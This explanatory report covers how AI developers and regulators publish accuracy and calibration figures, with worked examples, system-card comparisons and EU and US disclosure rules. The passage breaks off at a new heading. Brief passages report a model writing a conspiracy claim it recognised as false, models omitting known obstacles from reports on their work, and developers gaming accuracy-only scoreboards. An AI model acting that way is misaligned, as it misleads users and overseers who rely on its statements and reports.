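# Public reporting of AI accuracy and calibration: design, benefits and limits

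## What do accuracy and calibration figures say about an AI system?

Public reporting of AI accuracy and calibration means publishing figures on how often an AI system is right and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the same kinds of figures exist for systems that read medical scans or screen loan applications. Developers publish figures when they release a model, and outside testers publish their own. For example, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact scored chatbots' answers to 22 questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which is intended for the public, policymakers and the companies themselves.

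Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right, under a stated rule for what counts as right. Confidence is the probability the system gives that an answer is right, and calibration is how closely confidence matches results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 percent of the days for which she gives an 80 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a well-calibrated AI system is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence.

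### Twenty questions, two systems

For example, suppose a tester asks two systems, A and B, the same twenty factual questions and requests a confidence level with each answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 99% on all twenty | 90% on ten answers (9 right); 20% on five answers (1 right) |

A's accuracy is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and B's is 50 percent. On five questions B replied that it did not know, which testers call an abstention. Accuracy alone does not distinguish an abstention from a false answer, since neither counts as right.

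The error rate would show the difference, but testers divide the wrong answers by different totals. B's five wrong answers are 25 percent of the questions and 33 percent of the answers it gave. A third method appears in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. By that rule B scores 50 percent. A gave fewer wrong answers than B but scores 100 percent, because it gave a wrong answer whenever it lacked the right one. Only 20 percent of A's answers were false, so a reader who mistakes the hallucination rate for that share will overestimate it by a factor of five.

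In real results too, the most accurate model can differ from the one with the lowest hallucination rate. On the Artificial Analysis test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8 percent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) helps explain how a small model can have a low rate, using the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline to answer, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

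OpenAI also compares two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

### Accurate but badly calibrated, and the reverse

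System A stated 99 percent confidence on every question and was right on 80 percent, so it was overconfident by 19 points. Had it stated 60 percent, it would have been underconfident by 20 points. System B was right on nine of the ten answers it gave at 90 percent confidence and one of the five it gave at 20 percent. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers, though groups this small would prove little about a real system. It still got a third of the answers it gave wrong. A much less accurate system can be just as well calibrated. For example, a system that states 30 percent confidence every time and is right 30 percent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, even though 70 percent of its answers are wrong.

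*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests question answering by leading models. On the clean version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged 98.5 percent, but 83 percent were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7 percent, was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is thin. They ranked the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better, and Gemini and the supposed winner, Claude Opus 4.6,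 both came out at 0.103. Their human volunteer is better evidence. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5 percent right and still scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, so well-judged confidence must have made up for the missing accuracy. Five of the 15 models, meanwhile, scored worse than someone who guesses at random among the four options and states 25 percent each time.

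Calibration also doesn't measure how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If A had stated 80 percent on all twenty questions, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user would have no idea which four answers were wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes this point with a model that always states 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time. B's confidence is useful because it differs between answers and its high values are mostly on the right ones.

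A system's probabilities can be badly wrong and still help distinguish its successes from its failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it did settle. A mathematician could use such probabilities to decide which attempted proof to read first, but should not take them as the system's actual chances of success.

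### A figure for the system and a confidence for the answer

Every row of the table except the last describes a system as a whole. These system-level figures appear in a document or on a website, and they can cover calibration as well as accuracy. For example, Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranks models by accuracy and also lists their calibration error. Answer-level confidence is a number or phrase that accompanies a single answer, when someone has to decide what to do with it. Microsoft's *Guideline 11*, written for product designers, similarly distinguishes "global" explanations of an entire system from "local" explanations of each output.

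A's published figure of 80 percent is a fair estimate of the chance that an answer drawn at random from questions like the tester's is correct. It is only a starting point for judging a particular answer, because the question may be very easy or very hard for the system. Microsoft recommends system-level performance figures for deciding whether to adopt a system, how far to rely on it or how it compares with similar ones. It also warns designers against using these figures in place of alerts that the system may perform badly in a particular case.

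The confidence a system states for an individual answer is of little use without a published figure for how often such answers are right. The "99 percent" beside each of A's answers misleads readers until somebody publishes the finding that 80 percent of those answers are right. Readers can then interpret "99 percent" as 80 percent. Similarly, readers can believe B's "90 percent" because there is a record of how earlier answers with that label turned out.

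A calibration figure also depends on which measure of confidence it uses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a language model computes internally for each piece of text, the confidence it states when asked, and its behaviour, such as hedging or refusing. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, so a calibration figure based on internal probabilities may have little to do with what they read. Readers can also misunderstand confidence expressed in words. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80 percent, while people take it to mean about 65 percent.

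### Who reads the figures

An ordinary user mostly has to decide, many times a day, whether to accept an answer, check it or ignore it. A confidence estimate for the individual answer is directly relevant to that decision. A system-level figure matters less often, when the user is choosing an app or deciding whether to ask a chatbot about medicine at all.

A business buyer can't decide from accuracy or calibration alone whether to adopt a system, for which tasks, and how much human checking to pay for, as the twenty questions show. Suppose staff can check any answer at a fixed cost and always find the truth. If they accept all of A's answers, four errors get through. If they accept B's ten answers at 90 percent and look up the other ten questions themselves, one error gets through and the business pays for ten checks. If they check all twenty, no errors get through. B is then the better purchase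 if an undetected error costs the business more than about three checks and less than ten. If errors cost less than that, the business should use A and check nothing, and if they cost more, it should check everything, in which case neither system saves it any work. A buyer can make this calculation only if the results are broken down by confidence. Results broken down by type of case also matter because, as Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* puts it, whether AI works "is not binary" and depends on the use.

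Regulators need both the result and the method behind it to decide whether a developer's claim is true and whether a system is good enough for a sensitive use. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, notes in its *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* that a plain one-page summary may suit the average consumer but is inadequate as an auditable document for policymakers in high-stakes settings. Rival developers use the figures to see where they have fallen behind and to decide what to work on next or what to advertise.

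### Three claimed benefits and their conditions

People who favour publication expect it to help buyers choose better products, help users rely on AI when they should, and push developers to improve. Each of these benefits depends on a series of events that may not all happen.

Published figures lead to **better choice between products** only if buyers see them before choosing, understand them, care about them and have a real alternative. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), a study of laws that force companies to disclose information, calls this kind of chain an "action cycle" and lists the ways it fails at each link. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) argues that information has an effect only if its timing, location and format fit the way people already decide. A table deep in a technical document is a poor fit for someone installing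 an app. The figures must also be comparable, which for AI means using the same questions, marking and denominator, on cases that resemble the buyer's own. Even then, a single figure can lead to worse choices, because buyers care about several things. For example, a buyer who saw only accuracy would choose A over B however much harm an error would do.

**Appropriate reliance** means following a system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that the person must be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all twenty of A's answers gets 16 right, but by this standard has relied on A inappropriately four times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares the person's own first answer with the system's. Switching from a right answer to the system's wrong one is over-reliance, and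 keeping a wrong answer when the system's is right is under-reliance.

Answer-level confidence can help users decide which answers to rely on if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, if users interpret it as the system's designers intended, and if they have an alternative, such as their own knowledge or time to look the matter up. A system-level figure helps much less because, taken alone, it can only raise or lower reliance on all answers together. It can still help people who have a sense of how sure they are of their own answers. If they know that system A is right 80 percent of the time, they can keep their own answer when they are nearly certain and use A's when they would otherwise be guessing.

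*Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways hospital reporting can lead to better care, and all three also apply to AI developers. Customers may move to better providers (selection), an organisation may discover its own weak spots (change), or it may fear for its public image (reputation). A developer could discover its weak spots by running the tests and keeping the results private. Publication adds the threat of losing customers and reputation, but this leads to a better system only if the developer notices the threat and finds it easier to improve the system than to improve the published figures by other means.

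The number should also get worse when the system gets worse for its users, but accuracy can rise instead. Suppose B's developer trained it to guess on the five questions it had declined, with a one-in-five chance of getting each right. On average, B would gain one right answer and four wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 50 to 55 percent, and its error rate would rise from 25 to 45 percent of the questions. It would still move up a scoreboard that lists only accuracy. OpenAI argues that such scoreboards are one reason language models still give confident false answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, the paper behind the Artificial Analysis test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of most benchmarks. Their own scoring deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

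## What do AI developers publish now?

Developers publish many of their accuracy figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model at release. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document on its intended uses, test data and results. They wanted separate results for different groups of people, because a model can do well on average and badly on, say, older women. They also asked developers to explain how they estimated the uncertainty in each figure. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender, each with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the choice of test pictures.

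The documents have since become much longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) had 60 pages, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) had about 120. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, has 319, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards, and Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

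Most of the extra pages deal with dangers that hardly came up in 2019, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, and models that evade human control. Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to test for catastrophic risks and publish the results, which it does in system cards, among other places. Factual accuracy gets much less space. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has about 210 pages, two of which cover results on factual questions. Those two pages are in the chapter on alignment, which is about whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another chapter, of about 40 pages, has scores for coding, mathematics, medicine and other skilled work.

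### Anthropic's right, wrong and unsure answers

For those two pages, Anthropic used the public part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis. The model answers questions on 41 topics without web search, and each response is graded as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Anthropic then subtracts the share of incorrect answers from the share of correct ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57.

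Very different models could get this net score. A model would score 0.57 if it got 57 percent of the questions right and declined the rest, or if it never declined and got 78.5 percent right and 21.5 percent wrong. Anthropic also provides a bar chart of the shares of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined. Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2 percent, so it must have got between 77 and 78 percent right and about 20 percent wrong.

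Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower because the extra wrong answers outnumbered the extra right ones, but the difference was within the error bars. If the difference is real, the new model would suit a user who checks every answer, but not one who checks nothing. Anthropic put this result in the card's executive summary. If it had published only accuracy, readers would have seen only an improvement.

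A model can bluff often and still get a good net score if it gives enough correct answers to offset the wrong ones. For example, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 15th on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic was already using the three-way marking in April, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card, lists three factual tests, all run without web search. On one of them, an internal set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview got 60.1 percent right and the older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent. The summary calls this nearly a doubling, but the increase is about 47 percent. Nearly everyone relies on second-hand accounts of these documents, so readers will run into mistakes like this.

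The word "hallucination" causes more trouble. Anthropic reports in the September card that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than earlier models, and also that it gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5. Both can be true, because the results come from different tests:

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | What it measures | Size and error margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | Right answers minus wrong answers | Error bars, but no number of questions | Slightly below Mythos 5 |
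| Input hallucination (automated audit) | Average score for misreporting files, tool outputs or earlier messages | About 4,100 investigations; 95% confidence interval | Clearly better than previous models |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Share of prompts on which the model does not contradict its own stated belief | 904 prompts; 95% confidence interval | Worse than other Claude models since Mythos Preview |

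The MASK result concerns statements that a model makes despite recognising them as false, an error that a test of factual knowledge would miss. When a business's standing instructions called for a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote it. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised the claim as false but considered the request low-harm.

The table also shows that documentation is uneven within a single card. The MASK figure is based on 904 prompts, so a reader can work out that chance alone could move it by about two points either way. Anthropic does not say how many factual questions there were or who or what marked the answers, so the reader has to look these up with Artificial Analysis.

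Readers also cannot easily follow a measure from one card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has separate sections on false premises, missing-context hallucinations and overconfidence. The September card has no separate section on any of these topics, so a customer could not simply compare the two overconfidence sections to find out whether it had improved.

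### OpenAI, Google and xAI

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI model with web access to look for the errors. OpenAI also disclosed mistakes by an AI grader on a separate test, which involved images and self-harm. When staff examined responses the grader had marked as failures, they found that some were acceptable.

An error rate from this test can't be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic used difficult questions and allowed no web search, while OpenAI used ordinary requests, many of them presumably easy. The better model could easily have the higher error rate. Even comparisons within one Anthropic card can mix methods, because Anthropic takes most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards.

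OpenAI published a breakdown of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini in the GPT-5 system card. It justifies treating errors as worse than abstentions by citing its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

OpenAI's announcements are harder to interpret. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, describes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than the model's predecessor made on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for errors. These relative reductions don't show how often the model still makes errors, which someone deciding whether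 to ask ChatGPT about a drug dose needs to know. A 52.5 percent cut could be a fall from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, or from 2 percent to just under 1 percent.

xAI, the developer of Grok, gave both ends of the comparison when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It reported that the hallucination rate on a sample of real information-seeking requests had fallen from 12.09 to 4.22 percent. The two decimal places suggest more precision than such a sample is likely to support, but at least readers could see roughly how many errors remained.

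OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), does not include factual accuracy among its main findings. The card is a website with separate pages for different topics, many of them on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on AI that helps improve AI. It opens with seven points, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They cover matters such as hacking ability, resistance to misuse and whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and none of them is a factual error rate. The closest is a finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That could matter more than a score on factual questions to someone who gives a model a long task and reads only its final report.

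Google's model cards have been much shorter. The one for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has a table of benchmark scores, including 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. That score measures only accuracy, and no count of wrong answers or abstentions accompanies it. Readers could not tell from the table that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent on the Artificial Analysis test, where two Gemini 4 models now have the lowest rates.

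Companies also revise their system cards after release. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected charts labeled Mythos instead of Fable and changed which setting it reported as Fable 5's best on one test. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who quotes a figure from a system card should therefore give the version's date as well as the model's name.

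### Calibration is rarely included

Abstention figures give a rough idea of whether a model declines to respond when it lacks the answer, but they don't show whether its stated confidence is reliable.

Developers have published calibration results before. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's internal probabilities with its results on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007 after the initial training on text and rose to 0.074 after the further training that turned the model into the assistant people would use. In its 2024 paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it.

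Such figures are hard to find in the 2026 cards. Neither Anthropic's June card nor its September card lists a section on calibration in its table of contents. The June card has a section on overconfidence, but it belongs to a group of tests of how diligently the model investigates a problem. In November, Anthropic commented on the calibration of Mythos 5.2 in words. After specialist teams worked on biology scenarios with the model's help, Anthropic described it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, the model tended to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was. This warning is useful to biologists, but without a number nobody can tell whether the next model is better calibrated.

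These are only a few cards, but they suggest that developers don't routinely report calibration when they release a model. One likely reason is that companies now use the cards largely to argue that a model is safe enough to release, and overconfidence about everyday facts has little bearing on whether a model can help build a weapon. Calibration is also difficult to measure because chatbots don't normally attach a percentage to their answers. A developer has to ask for one, and the wording of the request may change the result. Neither reason would justify leaving out calibration for a product that shows its users a confidence level.

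### What an ordinary user sees

Few users will see these figures. The introduction to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), advertises a lower price, up to 30 percent faster output and feats such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but doesn't mention how often the model gets facts wrong. OpenAI's short public summary of the GPT-6 Astra card describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card for more. In their apps, companies have long relied on a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes, which stays the same however reliable the system is on the question asked.

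Even a user who finds Anthropic's factual score cannot apply it directly to the model they use. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, while the public uses Fable 5.1, whose safeguards can pass some requests about biology, cybersecurity or AI research to an older Claude model. The answer to a question about viruses may therefore come from a model with a different error rate. The test also excluded web search, which can correct a model's mistakes but can introduce others if the model misreads a page.

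Apps can show more specific information than a general warning. According to the June card, when Fable 5's safeguards divert a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice naming the model that handled it. An app could similarly display a reliability figure if the developer had measured one for that type of question.

System cards can still affect users indirectly, through the few people who read them closely. Jonathon Ready noticed in the 319-page card for Fable 5 that Anthropic had deliberately made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models. He complained in the title of an article, which Willison shared on June 10, that users would never know. By June 11 Anthropic had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to another Claude model, as its other safeguards already did, and had updated the card. Ready's objection was to a design decision rather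 than an accuracy figure, but he could not have raised it so soon if Anthropic had left the decision out of the card.

### Gaps in the public record

A buyer comparing several models must collect the details from system cards, announcements and leaderboards. Dhar, Sanchez Villegas, Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to assemble the evaluation details of three popular models in *EvalCards* (November 2025). They argue that current reporting makes results hard to reproduce, is not accessible enough to the people who need it, and serves regulators poorly. They propose a standard disclosure form for evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues asked for something similar in 2019, when the documents were short enough to read in a few minutes.

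The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers disclosure more broadly, including data, computing power and evaluations. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The fall may partly reflect new, tougher questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers found that developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. System cards mostly contain tests from before release, so without information about use, customers can't know how often a product gives them wrong answers, even if the developer publishes every test result in full.

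## What must be published by law, and what happens when a figure is false?

Developers publish the factual-accuracy figures in system cards voluntarily. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring chatbot developers to tell the public how often their chatbots get facts wrong. Laws that do require accuracy figures cover narrower groups of products, mainly those used to help make decisions about people's jobs, credit or medical care, and the figure usually goes to the organisation that buys the product. Consumer law doesn't require companies to publish a figure, but it bans them from deceiving customers with the figures they choose to advertise.

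The main disclosure rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Accuracy figure | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, in metrics the provider chooses | The organisation using the system; often also the public, through a database | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test results required, but not on factual accuracy in particular | Regulators, on request | In force since August 2025 |
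| US guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Recommended | Device users and the regulator | Draft |
| US health-records rule | Required for predictive tools | Users of certified software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | Not required | Nobody | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are intended for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and marking exams. Others are part of products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices.

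Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

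A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to tell the employer, but not the applicants, how accurate the software is. Applicants may still be able to look the figure up, because the Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers of most Annex III systems to enter their instructions in a public EU database. The exceptions include systems for policing and border control.

The provider must also keep a longer technical file for regulators, in which it explains why its metrics suit the system. But for most Annex III systems, the provider does the required assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to check the figure before the product goes on sale.

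The Act does not define accuracy, set a minimum or mention calibration. Suppose a lender's software estimates that a borrower has a 20 percent chance of defaulting. The provider could report how well the software ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, which is a common measure, without revealing whether 20 percent of such borrowers default. Article 13 calls, where applicable, for information that helps users interpret the output. A regulator could take that to include calibration, but a provider could plausibly disagree.

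None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and the EU postponed the duties with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their providers change the design significantly.

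### General-purpose models in the EU

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come under a separate chapter of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document their tests and the results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. They do have to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

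Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to publishing summaries of these assessments in some cases. A developer could meet all these duties without publishing a hallucination rate.

This leaves a practical problem for a company that builds a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool, on someone else's general-purpose model. The company becomes the provider of the tool and must declare its accuracy. The model's developer must give the company information such as the model's architecture, accepted inputs and training data, but the Act's list for these customers does not include test results. The company will have to test the tool itself, which it should do anyway, since a model's score on general questions is weak evidence of how well it sorts job applications.

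### Medical devices and health records in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that reads scans. Its January 2025 guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends telling users how a device's model performed in tests and what its limitations are. One appendix contains a sample model card, and another shows the card inside a 510(k) summary, which the FDA posts online when it clears a device as similar to one already on the market. A manufacturer that followed that example would make its performance figures public.

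The guidance is apparently still a draft, however, and its pages are marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on its agenda's "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources permit. Even the final version would be nonbinding. Guidance on devices that use generative AI is further behind. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

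Device makers do have binding duties. US law bans false or misleading labels on medical devices, and the FDA can demand test results before it lets a product onto the market. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer can make certain planned updates to an AI device after clearance without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes performance requirements and rules on labelling or notification. Users should therefore hear of changes that might make an accuracy figure obsolete.

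The FDA does not review many of the predictive tools that hospitals get with their health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has been responsible for these tools and certifies the software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These "source attributes" include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it works, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The legal text, in the government's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), requires quantitative measures of the tool's validity and fairness, using test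 data from the same source as the training data. Developers must also give results on data from elsewhere or state that they have none. The rule does not specify which metric to use, so a hospital comparing two sepsis alerts can receive different kinds of figures.

ONC has now abolished this requirement in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), known as HTI-5. The rule came out in October and takes effect on 28 December. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it removes both the duty to display source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it does not measure what the AI information cost.

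ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. When it proposed the change, it also cited "a lack of demonstrated clinical utility", in the words of Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That is weak evidence that the requirement failed, because ONC made the proposal in 2025, the first year the requirement applied, when it was too early to have demonstrated much about its effect on patients.

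Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model card requirement. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor the tools, and that it made no difference to them whether doctors opened the cards. Opposition led ONC to keep more than half of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but ONC did not change its plan on model cards. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the information will have to demand it in its contract with the supplier. A large hospital group can probably insist on that more easily than a small rural hospital.

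Nonalgorithmic also describes a government AI programme whose figures became public although nobody had a duty to publish them. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI had approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The approval of the extra 22 percent depended on human review, but the AI wasn't necessarily wrong about those requests, since it may only have passed them on for a human decision.

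### State laws and the NIST draft

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. None of these laws appears to require developers to publish a figure for accuracy or calibration. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A false hallucination rate would normally fall outside that ban, although general consumer law would still apply.

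New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 similarly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits cover how developers handle severe risks. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong tax deadline would not normally trigger an incident report in any of the three states.

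In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published an outline of a standard for documenting AI models and the datasets behind them. The outline is part of a pilot project in which NIST prepares early texts, called "zero drafts", with public comments and then offers them to private standards organisations, which can rewrite them. The standard is meant to give developers a common list of what to record. Companies could ignore it unless a law or a customer's contract required it. Companies that followed it could still choose accuracy measures that suited their products, so the standard would make documents easier to compare, but not necessarily the figures in them.

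### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces US consumer law, the company advertised an accuracy of over 98 percent on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its April 2025 complaint, the agency cited independent tests in which the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose content, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss.

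Workado had claimed that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Workado may not have made up the 98 percent figure, since something close to it might have been true of academic texts. But for customers who used the tool on blog posts or product reviews, it did little better than chance.

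The FTC charged Workado with deception under section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Workado agreed to a settlement order, which the FTC made final in August 2025. The company must not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, inform eligible customers of the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for several years. It did not have to pay a fine, but violating the order could lead to one.

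The order did not require Workado to publish the correct figure in future, so the company could comply by saying nothing about accuracy. It is also unclear how much evidence a company would need if it did want to advertise a figure. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises that the standards are still developing and will probably require information about both training and testing. The Workado case at least suggests that the tests should include the kinds of text for which the company sells the product.

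### Pieces' one in 100,000

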